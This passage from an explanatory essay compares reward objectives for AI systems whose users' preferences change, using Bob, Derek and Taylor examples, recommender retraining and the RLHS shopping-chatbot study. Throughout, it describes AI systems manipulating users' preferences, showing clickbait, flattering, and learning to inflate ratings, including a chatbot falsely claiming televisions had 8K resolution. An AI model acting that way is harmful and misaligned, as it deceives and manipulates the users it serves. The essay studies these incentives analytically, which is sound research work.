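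Carroll and colleagues object that this approach assumes we can trust the judgement of future selves, which is doubtful if somebody has unduly influenced them. The objection is stronger for Bob than for the person considering marriage, because Bob's system chooses on his behalf and can produce a Bob who approves of its choice. The person considering marriage is choosing for themselves, and neither choice will produce a self who approves of it.

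### Which selves real-time reward favours

Over $H$ steps, constant inaction gives a real-time total of $10H$. Constant influence gives −100 at the first step and 100 at each of the other $H-1$ steps, or $100H - 200$ altogether. Influence is therefore better when $90H > 200$, which is true from $H = 3$ onwards. Over two steps inaction wins by 20 to 0, but over three steps influence wins by 100 to 30, and over ten steps by 800 to 100. (One table in the appendix to Carroll and colleagues lists this influence as optimal at every horizon, but their main text gives the same threshold as the arithmetic here.)

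Natural Bob's objection counts only once, however long the horizon, because he is no longer present after the first step. Influenced Bob scores every remaining step, and he gives exposure 100 points, whereas natural Bob would have given inaction 10. So a system can raise its total either by serving the person better by their present standards or by turning them into someone who gives higher scores to what it provides.

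In the second version of Alice's story, the assistant does the latter by soothing her worries about her health. The kitchen robot also does this by blocking the plates until the player comes to prefer onions, just as it would under final reward.

Real-time reward has no built-in preference for later selves. If Bob starts out influenced, one step of inaction loses 100 points and returns him to his natural state. If natural Bob scored inaction at 100 and influenced Bob scored exposure at only 10, the system would return Bob to his natural state over any horizon of three or more steps. In Derek's case, too, real-time reward does better than the objectives that rely on a single self. The Derek who has become a poet scores each step at −10, and these scores count, so the assistant leaves him alone.

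The rule therefore favours whichever reachable self scores its own moments highest, after subtracting any reward lost in producing that self. Whether this is a good self to favour depends on why its scores are high. Diana gives the same scores as Bob, so real-time reward selects constant nudging for her too. Many people would welcome that result, because exercise leaves her energised.

### Why a long horizon encourages influence

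In Bob's case, influence lowers reward once, then raises it at every later step. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind in their Theorem 1, which applies to a 2-reward DR-MDP. In this setting, the person can have only two reward functions, here labelled $\theta_{\text{old}}$ and $\theta_{\text{new}}$, and actions have deterministic outcomes. The person starts with $\theta_{\text{old}}$ and acquires $\theta_{\text{new}}$ only if the system takes a particular influence action in a particular reachable state, and the change is permanent.

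The theorem compares long-run averages. Let $U_{\text{RT}}$ be the real-time total over the first $h$ steps when the system follows policy $\pi$ from state $s$ and cognitive state $\theta$. The average is

$$\bar{r}(\pi, s, \theta) = \lim_{h \to \infty} \frac{1}{h}\, U_{\text{RT}}$$

Let $s'$ be the state immediately after the influence action, and let $\Pi_{\text{old}}$ be the set of policies that never cause the change. The theorem says that if the number of states is finite and some policy $\pi$ satisfies

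$$\bar{r}(\pi, s', \theta_{\text{new}}) - \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_{\text{old}}} \bar{r}(\pi', s_0, \theta_{\text{old}}) > \epsilon$$

for some positive $\epsilon$, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive over any sufficiently long horizon. In other words, if the new self can be kept more satisfied on average than the old self ever could be, every optimal policy eventually produces the new self.

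The proof constructs a policy that takes the shortest route to the state where influence is possible, changes the person, and then treats the new self at least as well as $\pi$ does. Getting there takes a fixed number of steps, so any reward lost on the way, averaged over the horizon, shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows and doesn't affect the long-run average. This policy's average is therefore more than $\epsilon$ higher than that of any policy in $\Pi_{\text{old}}$, and over a long enough horizon $h$ its total is higher by more than $\epsilon h$.

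If each policy's actions depend only on the current state, $\Pi_{\text{old}}$ contains finitely many policies, so beyond some horizon none of them can be optimal. The conclusion still holds if actions can also depend on the time left. With finitely many states and no chance events, a long course of action consists almost entirely of repeated cycles, and its average can't exceed the best cycle's by more than an amount that shrinks to zero as the horizon grows.

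Influencing a person can earn more total reward than inaction even when the initial loss is very large. Suppose the old self scores every step of inaction at 10. Changing the person scores −1,000 on the first step, and the new self scores every later step at 11. Over $H$ steps, inaction totals $10H$ and influence totals $-1000 + 11(H-1)$, so influence scores higher from $H = 1012$. If each step is a day, a system planning three years ahead would make someone miserable to produce a slightly more satisfied successor. The calculation ignores the old self's opinion of that successor's life.

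The theorem has a narrow scope. Real people can change in more than two ways, chance often plays a part, and many of their changes are reversible. Bob's change is reversible because he returns to his natural state if the AI does nothing, so the theorem does not cover the conspiracy example. We know that influence wins there only because we can add up the scores directly.

The theorem applies only if the new self can reach a higher average reward than the old one. When the averages are equal, whether influence is optimal can keep changing with the horizon. Carroll and colleagues give a contrived case in which it is optimal over every odd horizon and suboptimal over every even one.

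They describe the theorem's conditions as weak. This is partly reasonable, because at least one of the ways a system might change someone would probably lead to higher scores. But the result would need a further proof to cover many reward functions, or changes that may reverse by chance. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the influence is harmful, since a lasting recovery from depression could satisfy its conditions as easily as a lasting belief in conspiracy theories.

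### Overruling both selves

Natural Bob and influenced Bob disagree, so any policy will disappoint one of them. But Carroll and colleagues give another example in which both selves agree and real-time reward still selects a policy both consider worse. At each step the system either influences the person or does nothing, which leaves them in their original state or returns them to it. The original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. The influenced self scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both selves therefore think the system should never influence the person.

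Over three steps, the real-time optimum is to influence the person twice and then do nothing:

| How the policy is scored | Never influence | Influence twice, then stop |
|---|---|---|
| By the original self throughout | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | 0 + 0 + 5 = 5 |
| By the influenced self throughout | 25 + 25 + 25 = 75 | 20 + 20 + 25 = 65 |
| In real time | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | 0 + 20 + 25 = 45 |

Whichever self is present takes off 5 points for each act of influence. But the influence ensures that the influenced self will score the next step, and that self gives 20 more points than the original to anything the system does. The original self judges the first step in both columns, and after that the columns have different judges.

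The result is the same in the altered version of Bob's case, where influenced Bob scores inaction at 101 and exposure at 100. Real-time reward favours two exposures followed by inaction, which total 101, over constant inaction, which totals 30, even though both Bobs prefer constant inaction.

This failure differs from a bias towards one self's preferences, because neither self prefers the chosen policy. The influenced self exists for longer but gets a policy it considers worse. Real-time reward favours high scores here, regardless of what the self giving them wants.

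Carroll and colleagues argue that when a person's different selves agree on the best policy, the system should respect the person's autonomy and follow that policy. They would leave any comparison between selves to the person's own judgement, which they think the reward functions ought to reflect already. They recognise that someone might disagree and say the system should influence the person if the influenced self really would experience more reward. Their position seems right if both selves have considered everything that matters to them, including how satisfied they will be. It is less clear if the selves rated only the system's actions and overlooked the difference in how good their lives would feel.

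### Are the scores comparable?

The real-time optimum in this example depends on the influenced self's extra 20 points. Subtracting 20 from all of that self's scores gives the two selves identical reward functions, with 5 for inaction and 0 for influence. This doesn't change how the influenced self ranks policies, but it makes constant inaction the real-time optimum.

Adding a constant $c$ to one self's reward function changes a policy's real-time total by $c$ for every step at which that self is present, so a positive $c$ favours policies that keep that self around for longer. The simpler rule of adding both selves' whole-course totals avoids this problem, because $c$ changes every policy's total by the same amount, $cH$. Real-time reward therefore makes an especially strong assumption about intertemporal comparability, namely that the different selves' rewards share a zero point as well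 as a unit.

Choices alone can't supply this zero point. If someone chooses inaction over influence, a reward function that scores them 5 and 0 fits the choice as well as one that scores them 25 and 20. The zero point has to come from another source, such as ratings on a fixed scale, and using those requires assuming that a given rating means the same thing to each self.

A defender of real-time reward can accept this assumption and argue that, if Bob's scores are correct and comparable, turning him into a conspiracy theorist really is best for him over three steps. On this view, the conclusion sounds wrong only because we doubt the scores. If natural Bob thought the change was that bad, he should have scored the first exposure far below −100.

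Carroll and colleagues answer that this defence rests on two contested assumptions. The first is that a person's good over time is the sum of their good at each moment. The philosopher James Griffin criticised this as the "totting-up" model of well-being, and others have argued that the story of a life matters in its own right. Carroll and colleagues don't pursue this objection, since their own objectives all add up rewards. They also take no position on the second assumption, comparability. But they say that even if it holds in principle, the learned scores would have to be accurate enough to compare, and current methods readily confuse lasting preferences with passing moods and biases. Letting natural Bob adjust his low score to prevent the change would invite influenced Bob to raise his own scores in reply.

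This answer doesn't refute real-time reward. Someone who believes that well-being consists of momentary satisfaction, and that we can measure it accurately, has a principled reason to accept the objective and what it implies for Bob. But the answer does show that letting each self judge its own moment doesn't by itself make the objective neutral. The defender has assumed a theory of well-being, and the choice of policy can depend on a zero point that neither self's preferences determine.

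### Myopic reward

Myopic reward also makes the present self the judge, but only of the next step. At each time $t$, the system chooses the action that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

There is no longer a sum over future rewards, so nothing that happens after this step counts. The present self has complete authority over the current action but no say over the next one, when a different self may be present.

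Real-time reward leads to influence by giving the system credit for future scores. Myopic reward is meant to prevent this by making the system ignore the future, so that it can't gain anything by improving later scores. In Bob's case, this works if he starts out natural. He scores exposure at −100, so the system does nothing, and he stays natural. But if he starts out influenced, the system exposes him at every step, and he stays a conspiracy theorist. Myopic reward can therefore preserve whichever state Bob starts in, much as initial reward does. The two differ if Bob starts out influenced and later returns to his natural state by chance. Under initial reward, the system would influence him again, whereas a myopic system would respond to his new preferences and stop exposing him.

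Myopia also prevents influence that people may later be glad of. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100, so a myopic trainer never nudges her off the couch, however much she would enjoy exercising once she started. A system that considers only one step can't accept a short-term loss for a larger gain later, which rules out much of what people want from a teacher or a coach.

Myopic reward does not rule out all harmful influence, as the clickbait example from Carroll and colleagues shows. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a user who trusts the recommendations scores clickbait at 4 and news at 3, but a user disillusioned by clickbait scores nothing above 1. A myopic recommender shows the trusting user clickbait because it scores higher now. A recommender that looked two steps ahead would show news first, because news followed by clickbait totals 7, while starting with clickbait totals at most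 5.

The recommender would show clickbait even if the user's trust never changed, so the user's disillusionment is a side effect, not its aim. The example still meets the definition of an influence incentive, which includes side effects, because the optimal action changes how the user will evaluate later recommendations. That action is optimal because the trusting user enjoys the clickbait in the moment, although the disillusioned user bears the consequences.

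Carroll and colleagues suggest that chatbot flattery can work similarly. A model trained only on approval of its next reply may tailor that reply to something it detects about the user's state of mind, without planning further ahead.

### How the horizon changes the incentives

Earlier researchers disagreed about how long the horizon should be. Some recommended keeping systems myopic to avoid influence incentives, while others gave examples of influence within a single step or found that a longer horizon could remove some incentives. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects of the horizon's length.

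A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If teaching someone a difficult idea or manipulating their preferences takes at least $N$ steps, a system trained with a horizon shorter than $N$ steps can't do it during training, so it can't learn that doing it increases reward.

With more time, later reward can also make up for the reward lost by influencing someone. The system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist in a single step, but under real-time reward this isn't worthwhile over one or two steps. It is worthwhile over three, even though the system's abilities are the same.

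Looking more steps ahead can make a recommender count the harm its influence does, such as the disappointment that follows clickbait. Over a fixed number of steps, the best real-time policy shows news until the last step, when it shows clickbait because no later disappointment remains to be counted. A recommender that keeps replanning at least two steps ahead never reaches a last step, so it keeps showing news. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

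These effects can combine to make influence the best choice only over periods of intermediate length. In one of their constructed examples, influence takes two steps and loses 10 points at each. The influenced person then scores the next step at 9, the one after at 8, and so on down, while leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. Influence is impossible over one step, a bad choice over two to five, and the best choice over six to fifteen. From sixteen steps onwards it is a bad choice again, because the influenced person's scores have fallen so far.

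Changing a system's horizon can alter each of its effects on people differently. A longer horizon might stop a recommender from showing clickbait but also let it learn how to make its users addicted. Shortening the horizon to prevent the addiction could bring the clickbait back. So no choice of horizon is safe in general, and the horizon partly determines whose evaluations count. Under real-time reward, a short horizon leaves out both the later selves who would regret an action and those who would be pleased that it changed them.

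### Recommender systems and repeated retraining

Recommender systems are the clearest real counterparts to both objectives. Carroll and colleagues argue that those trained by reinforcement learning implicitly optimise real-time reward. Their developers usually equate the reward at each step with engagement, such as a click, which reflects the user's state at that moment. The sum of predicted clicks over many recommendations is therefore a sum of evaluations by successive selves. Whether developers train such a system on logged behaviour or on simulated users who imitate past behaviour, the rewards come from people's reactions at the time.

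This comparison treats engagement as the person's evaluation, which is a considerable simplification. People click on things that they don't think are good for them, and a minute of watching may be worth much less to one self than to another. This difference in worth is hidden from the designer because clicks and minutes are measured on the same scale at every time.

A chatbot's objective would also resemble real-time reward if users rated every reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and developers trained the model to maximise the total over a whole conversation. When Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2024, they were not aware of developers commonly doing this. They also reported that most recommenders in use at the time were myopic, choosing each item for its own predicted engagement and related measures.

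However, a recommender that chooses one item at a time may still behave as if it were planning ahead. Carroll and colleagues point to YouTube's system in 2016, which chose videos by the watch time it predicted for the user's whole session. One part of such a system predicts a long-term measure, $\hat{Q}(s,a)$, from the user's situation $s$ and a candidate video $a$, and another part recommends the video with the highest prediction. Neither part plans a sequence, but session watch time depends on what the system recommends afterwards, and repeated retraining feeds the effects of those later recommendations back into the predictions.

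Suppose outrage videos lengthen a session only when more outrage videos follow. At first the system recommends a mixture of videos, so each outrage video has a small benefit in the logs, and the system starts to recommend them slightly more often. In the next logs, outrage videos follow one another more often, so the predicted benefit of the first one rises and the system recommends still more.

This is a form of policy iteration, a standard method in reinforcement learning. Retraining the predictor estimates how well the current policy does in the long run, and choosing the video with the highest estimate improves the policy. If the estimates are accurate enough, repeating these two steps leads to the policy that a long-horizon system would choose. Carroll and colleagues conclude that such a recommender's effective horizon may be as long as the longest horizon among the measures it optimises.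 A company could therefore believe it was using myopic reward, in which only the present user counts, while retraining moved the system towards real-time reward over the whole session.

They acknowledged that the argument has practical limits. Accurate long-term predictions are hard, users and content keep changing, and real recommenders also filter and reorder their suggestions to add variety. They knew of no work measuring how much these factors reduce a recommender's ability to influence people, and left open whether deployed systems trained by reinforcement learning discover harmful long-term strategies at all.

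## Counterfactual objectives, which judge by the person the AI left alone

Under final and real-time reward, a system can raise its score by changing the preferences of the person who judges it. Initial reward prevents this by always using the person's initial preferences, but then the person can never outgrow them. Carroll and colleagues discuss three objectives meant to avoid these problems by using the preferences the person would have had without the system. Each uses the inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ (short for "no operation"), as its baseline.

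### Natural-shifts reward

The natural-shifts objective scores each step by the reward functions the person would have had at that step if the system had done nothing. The best policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t=\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

The states and actions in this formula result from the system's policy, $\pi$, but the probabilities come from the natural reward evolution, in which the system does nothing. So the formula scores what the system does by the preferences the person might have had if the system had done nothing.

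Natural-shifts reward allows a person's standards to develop. Without the therapy chatbot, Charlie would eventually have questioned his unhealthy patterns of thought. From the point when he would have done so, the reward is based on the standards he would have had, even if the chatbot has kept him from changing.

A system also gains nothing by producing a self that is easier to please, because no policy can change how likely each self is to do the scoring. Left alone, Bob stays in his natural state, so natural Bob scores all three steps and the system does nothing. Because the probabilities are fixed, adding a constant to one self's scores changes every policy's total equally. The selves' scores therefore need to share a unit but not a zero point, whereas real-time reward requires both.

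Counterfactual objectives reduce lock-in but don't eliminate it. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, inaction would return him to his natural state by the second step, so influenced Bob scores the first step and natural Bob scores the other two. The best plan is to expose him once and then stop, which scores 100 + 10 + 10 = 120, whereas initial reward would have the system expose him every time. But Carroll and colleagues find that if the system replans at every step, it never stops exposing him. Bob is still a conspiracy theorist each time the system makes a new plan, so influenced Bob always judges the plan's first step, and the system replans before it reaches the steps that natural Bob would judge.

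Derek's case shows the drawback of judging by a self who may not exist. Without the assistant, Derek would never take up writing and would stay ambitious, so the ambitious Derek judges every step. The assistant therefore turns him into a poet who hates that life, and the Derek who now exists has no say. Whenever a person would not have changed on their own, natural-shifts reward is the same formula as initial reward, so only the first self's preferences count.

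A pupil might likewise never have come to enjoy mathematics without a tutor. Natural-shifts reward would evaluate every lesson by the dislike she would have felt without the tutor, even after she has come to love the subject. Carroll and colleagues say that an AI with this objective forgoes helping people improve their reward functions beyond what would have happened anyway.

If chance affects who Bob would have become without the system, the objective weights each possible Bob's judgment by its probability. Suppose his friends might convert him without the system's help, so that at some step he would have a 40 per cent chance of being a conspiracy theorist. Exposure at that step scores 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × (−100) = −20, and inaction scores 0.4 × (−100) + 0.6 × 10 = −34. The system therefore exposes him, although he would probably have stayed natural. It would do so even if it could see that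 he was natural at the time, because the formula uses the probabilities rather than his actual state.

### Constrained real-time reward

Constrained real-time reward puts the real person back in charge but doesn't let the system change them. It maximises the real-time total subject to a condition:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[U_{\text{RT}}\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) = P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

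Here $U_{\text{RT}}$ is the real-time total, and $\xi^\theta$ is the sequence of cognitive states $(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1})$. The system may use only policies that leave every such sequence exactly as likely as it would be if the system did nothing. Each self then judges its own step, but the system cannot influence which selves do the judging.

In Bob's case, exposure at either of the first two steps would make him a conspiracy theorist at the next one, so the constraint rules out exposure at those steps. The constraint doesn't cover the effect of the last action, because the sequence ends with the self who is present when the system takes that action. But natural Bob scores exposure at −100, so the system does nothing then too. It also leaves Derek alone. The ambitious Derek would have preferred a life of poetry, so he isn't a dictator here, even though he is the only Derek who ever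 exists.

A system could still file Bob's tax return, as long as this didn't change how he evaluates anything. But a cognitive state includes beliefs and moods, so an informative answer or a cheering remark may break the rule. Carroll and colleagues warn that the objective may limit a system to inaction or something close to it. They list optimal policies for five examples, and in all five the policy they give for this objective is inaction.

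The constraint also stops a system from protecting people, because it treats preventing a change in the same way as causing one. If Bob's friends were about to convert him, showing him a good rebuttal would make his conversion less likely than if the system did nothing. That would depart from his natural reward evolution, so the system isn't allowed to show it.

### ParetoUD

Carroll and colleagues point out that under any of the other objectives they compare, some self can end up worse off, by its own standards, than if the system had never existed. They propose an objective that prevents this. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected total for policy $\pi$ when $R_\theta$ scores every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable, or UD, if

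$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

Inaction always passes this test, because the test compares it with itself. So ParetoUD also requires a policy to be Pareto efficient among those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is at least as good according to every self and better according to at least one. ParetoUD accepts any policy that meets both conditions.

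The idea comes from game theory, where a deal is "individually rational" if no party would do better by walking away. It doesn't require comparing rewards between selves at different times, because each self compares policies only on its own scale. It also never overrules selves who agree on the best policy, because any policy that is worse for some self fails the efficiency condition. In the example where optimising real-time reward leads the AI to influence a person against the wishes of both selves, the AI does nothing under ParetoUD.

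Every self has the same veto, but it is more useful to a self who likes the default. Each switch from inaction to exposure lowers natural Bob's total by 110 points, so he vetoes every policy that might expose him, leaving only inaction. This gives natural Bob his highest possible total, 30, and influenced Bob his lowest, −300. Influenced Bob's veto is useless because no policy is worse for him than inaction. Raising his score for exposure, even to a million, would not change the outcome.

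The self who benefits may never exist. In Derek's case, the unhappy Derek vetoes the life of a poet, so the assistant does nothing and Derek stays ambitious. The Derek who exists gives up what he most wants because a Derek who will never exist would object to it. The reverse happens under natural-shifts reward, where the unhappy Derek exists but has no say.

Carroll and colleagues describe ParetoUD as guaranteeing "no harm to any 'self' by construction". That is true only if harming a self means giving it a policy it ranks below inaction. One example is the man who drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. Among the policies they list, ParetoUD selects the one that makes him anxious enough to aim for three, so that he drinks two. Every version of him wants at least two units, so every version prefers this to his drinking one. The anxiety lowers the new self's scores by the same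 amount whatever the system does, so it doesn't affect that self's ranking. Yet the man's score for his own situation has fallen from −1 to −5. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess.

Pettigrew's adoption cases raise the same problem. Carroll and colleagues present unambiguous desirability as a generalisation of his requirement that people approve of a nudge both before and after it. But they apply the test to each self's own scores, whereas he applies it to a weighted average. Both selves in his second adoption case prefer parenthood, so an AI optimising ParetoUD would nudge the man out of a life he values at 120 into one he would then value at 12.

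### Taylor's choice of career

ParetoUD can also recommend action that seems plainly helpful. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The AI system has a single step, in which it can persuade Taylor to pursue either career or do nothing, which leaves Taylor stuck. The stuck Taylor thinks the two careers are equally good. A Taylor who had become a cook would prefer cooking, and a Taylor who had become a teacher would prefer teaching. All three think staying stuck is the worst outcome.

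No policy is best for all three, so the case is normatively ambiguous. But both careers pass the UD test, and each is better than inaction according to every self, so inaction fails the efficiency condition. (*Constructive Alignment* is therefore mistaken when it describes inaction as always satisfying ParetoUD. Inaction always satisfies the UD part.)

Constrained real-time reward does worse if the interaction lasts longer than one step. Becoming a cook or a teacher before the last step would change Taylor's later cognitive states, so the objective keeps Taylor stuck until then, even though every version of Taylor would rather move on.

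ParetoUD allows any way of breaking the tie between the careers, and the tie-break decides whether a contented cook or a contented teacher comes to exist. A company that took money from cookery schools could always recommend cooking and still comply. Tossing a coin would give both possible selves a chance, but the designer would have to add that judgement about fairness. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a rule from social choice theory could share out the gains over inaction fairly. If that rule compared the size of the gains, it would need the intertemporal comparability that ParetoUD was designed to avoid.

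The result also depends on which selves are reachable. Suppose the system could turn Taylor into someone who loves being stuck, by a method it would never use. That Taylor would be reachable and could veto both careers. Carroll and colleagues note that adding another self makes the UD test stricter, so the more ways a system has of changing someone, the less ParetoUD may allow it to do for them. That might be sensible caution about powerful systems, but it also gives a say to selves nobody intends to create.

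### What counts as leaving someone alone

All three objectives depend on what counts as doing nothing. For the recommender that shows either clickbait or news, Carroll and colleagues somewhat arbitrarily treat showing news as doing nothing, because they expect a recommender based on upvotes, such as Reddit's, to show news by default.

That choice can determine the outcome. Suppose Bob's feed showed him conspiracy theories unless the system removed them. Constant exposure would then be the baseline, which natural Bob scores at −300 and influenced Bob at 300. Removing a single item would lower influenced Bob's score by 200 points, so he would veto it, and ParetoUD would keep exposing Bob at every step. Constrained real-time reward would have to let him become a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. Natural-shifts reward would use influenced Bob's scores for every step after the first. Both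 Bobs' scores are the same as before, so all three objectives give an advantage to whoever set the default.

Researchers who study algorithmic amplification, or how much a platform's ranking system boosts some content over other content, face the same difficulty. According to Carroll and colleagues, they have perhaps most often used a feed that shows the newest posts first as their baseline. Others have used a different recommender, random recommendations or no platform at all. A newest-first feed is biased towards people who post often. Someone who left the platform might change quite differently from someone who stayed and saw random posts, and each would be a different "Bob left alone".

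Even an agreed baseline removes the influence of only one system. Friends, advertisers and other companies' products still shape the person. Suppose two apps both show Bob conspiracy theories, and if either did nothing, the other would still convert him. If influence is defined by comparison with inaction, neither app influences Bob's reward function, even though together they have made him a conspiracy theorist. If both apps' makers adopted natural-shifts reward, each app would be judged after the first step by the Bob who believes the conspiracy theories.

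*Constructive Alignment* makes the related criticism that a baseline of no intervention helps to limit manipulation but is inadequate if a person's existing preferences are developing in a harmful direction, as in addiction. It suggests that the right comparison depends on the setting. For an educational system, that might be what a human tutor would have done.

The best defence of an inaction baseline is that a company is responsible for the changes its system makes to people, and less clearly responsible for changes that would have happened anyway. This distinction can matter even if the natural course of events isn't ideal. It is a plausible reason to be cautious about influence, and Carroll and colleagues recommend particular caution where inaction is hard to define. But it is a moral view about what companies owe their users, and it doesn't show that the selves who would have existed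 anyway are better judges, or that deferring to them is neutral.

### Limiting the amount of influence

A proposal from 2026 differs in kind from these objectives. *Constructive Alignment* would have a system maximise its estimate of a person's well-being within several limits, one of which is a budget for influence. At each time $t$, it measures how far the system has moved the person's preferences away from where they would have been under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

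$$\Delta_\theta(t;\pi,\pi_0) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

Here $d$ is some measure of distance between preference states. The sum of these distances over the whole interaction may not exceed a budget $B$, and no single distance may exceed a limit $\delta_{\max}$. With a budget of zero, the constraint is close to the condition in constrained real-time reward. A larger budget allows teaching and persuasion.

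A weakness of the measure is that it compares average preference states. A system equally likely to push someone towards either of two political extremes could leave the average unchanged and use none of the budget, even though it was certain to change the person drastically.

Another limit requires that the person, looking back at the end, not be too dissatisfied with what happened compared with readily available alternatives, which gives the final self a partial veto. Under final reward, the system could manufacture that self's approval, but the influence budget restricts how far it can do so here.

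The system also may not make the factual beliefs that shape someone's preferences less accurate on average. This rule could distinguish Bob from Diana, whose scores are identical, because it uses information that the reward functions leave out. Showing Bob false conspiracy theories would break the rule, but nudging Diana to exercise would not necessarily do so.

*Constructive Alignment* doesn't specify the distance measure, the size of the budget or the baseline, so designers who adopted this approach would have to choose them. It presents its limits as value judgements that others may dispute. The budget also treats a move out of addiction the same as a move into it, if the distances are equal.

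Other recent work deals with changing preferences without considering influence. *BECON* (2026) trains an agent to balance several goals while the weights on those goals drift. Each new set of weights is a blend of the old one and a random draw:

$$\omega_{t+1} = \Pi_{\Omega}\big((1-\rho_\omega)\,\omega_t + \rho_\omega\,\overline{\omega}_t\big)$$

Here $\omega_t$ is the current set of weights, $\overline{\omega}_t$ is the random draw, $\rho_\omega$ sets the speed of the drift, and $\Pi_\Omega$ keeps the result a valid set of weights. The agent's actions do not appear in the formula, so the agent can follow someone's changing preferences but can't cause the changes. Real-time reward would therefore be the same with or without the constraint on influence.

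### The objectives compared

The table below compares these three objectives with the four from earlier sections, using verdicts from Carroll and colleagues. Where several policies tie for best, they list the least desirable one. A tick means they think the policy balances the selves acceptably, and a cross means they don't. They describe these marks as their own judgements and expect some readers to disagree. Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD get a tick in both cases, but a rule that the system should never do anything would get the same two ticks.

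| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Is there a dictator? | Bob and the conspiracy theories | Derek and poetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The first self's, at every step | Yes, the first self | Do nothing ✓ (if he starts out influenced, expose him ✗) | Encourage him ✗ |
| Final reward | The last self's, at every step | No, because the policy affects who the last self is | Expose him ✗ | Encourage him until the last step ✗ |
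| Real-time reward | Each self's, for its own step | No | Expose him, over three or more steps ✗ | Do nothing ✓ |
| Myopic reward | The present self's, for the next step only | Only over the current action | Do nothing ✓ (if he starts out influenced, expose him ✗) | Encourage him ✗ |
| Natural-shifts reward | That of the selves who would have existed under inaction | The first self, if the person would not have changed anyway | Do nothing ✓ | Encourage him ✗ |
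| Constrained real-time reward | Each self's, for its own step, with the selves fixed by the baseline | No | Do nothing ✓ | Do nothing ✓ |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable self's, each with a veto | No | Do nothing ✓ | Do nothing ✓ |

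## Whether people's evaluations depend on when they are asked

Bob and Derek are invented, as are the numbers used to make their selves disagree. The argument matters in practice only if real people's evaluations also change over time and AI systems can change them. There is evidence for both, but much of it is not about changes in what people want.

Suppose a man rates a shop's assistant four out of five when he buys a television, and two out of five a week later. Any of three changes could produce these same ratings. His beliefs may have changed, because he discovered that the television lacks a feature the assistant promised. He may be in a worse mood. Or his preferences may have changed, so that he now cares less about television and more about reading.

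His earlier and later selves clearly conflict only if his preferences have changed. If the assistant misled him, his earlier self would presumably also have given two points if he had known the truth. If he is in a bad temper, he may go back to four when it passes. But if he has stopped caring about television, neither better information nor a better mood will make his two evaluations agree. A rough test is therefore whether the disagreement would remain if both selves had the same facts and any passing moods were gone.

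A cognitive state in a DR-MDP covers all three, so evidence that ratings change can support the argument's first premise without supporting its fifth, that nothing in the preferences settles which self should lose. When one self is mistaken about the facts, there is usually good reason to side with the other. But the categories overlap in practice, since someone who comes to believe that his doctors are plotting against him will soon want different things from them.

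### Ratings before and after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, asked the same people for their evaluations twice. They suspected that someone who rates an AI's advice immediately is partly rating their own forecast of how things will turn out, which the advice can inflate. To test this, they trained two versions of a small language model, Llama-3-8B, to advise shoppers. One learned from feedback given straight after the conversation, and the other from feedback given after a simulation had shown how the purchase turned out. They call the second method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

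They then recruited 200 people online, and half used each version. Each person saw a list of products with hidden features, received a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television, and could ask the chatbot about the feature or the price. The chatbot had generated its answers in advance. After deciding whether to buy, people rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

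| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |

True utility is −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and 1 for buying the cheapest product that meets it, with lower positive scores for more expensive products that also meet it. People's first ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, but they did for the other chatbot.

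The fall from 3.74 to 2.65 is large, but it reflects a change of belief. The experimenters told each shopper what to want, and the same requirement applied at both ratings. Disappointment may have lowered some second ratings too, which would be a change of mood. The theory behind the experiment also holds preferences fixed. It compares a person's foresight value with a hindsight value:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b^H}\big[EU(s, z;\theta^H)\big] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\big[EU(s, z;\theta^H)\big]$$

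Here $s$ is the state of the world after the conversation, $z$ is the person's state of mind, and $EU$ is the expected utility of what follows. The symbol $\theta^H$ stands for the person's preferences alone, unlike $\theta$ in a DR-MDP. The two formulas differ only in where the estimate of $s$ comes from. In the foresight formula it comes from the person's beliefs, $b^H$, which the chatbot may have distorted, and in the hindsight formula it comes from a separate simulation, $P^W$.

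It is also doubtful that people ranked the chatbots differently at the two times. Before they knew the outcome, the average ratings differed by 0.05 points, which could easily be chance with about 100 people using each chatbot. After they knew it, the chatbot trained on hindsight feedback was rated more than a point higher on average. The shoppers were close to indifferent at first, so the two sets of ratings do not show normative ambiguity.

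The experiment does support the idea that a system can learn to inflate the ratings it receives. As training on immediate feedback continued, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero, and in one example the chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution. However, a larger language model played the customer during training. The responses of the 200 people show how humans react to the finished chatbots, but not that training on human feedback would have produced the same chatbots.

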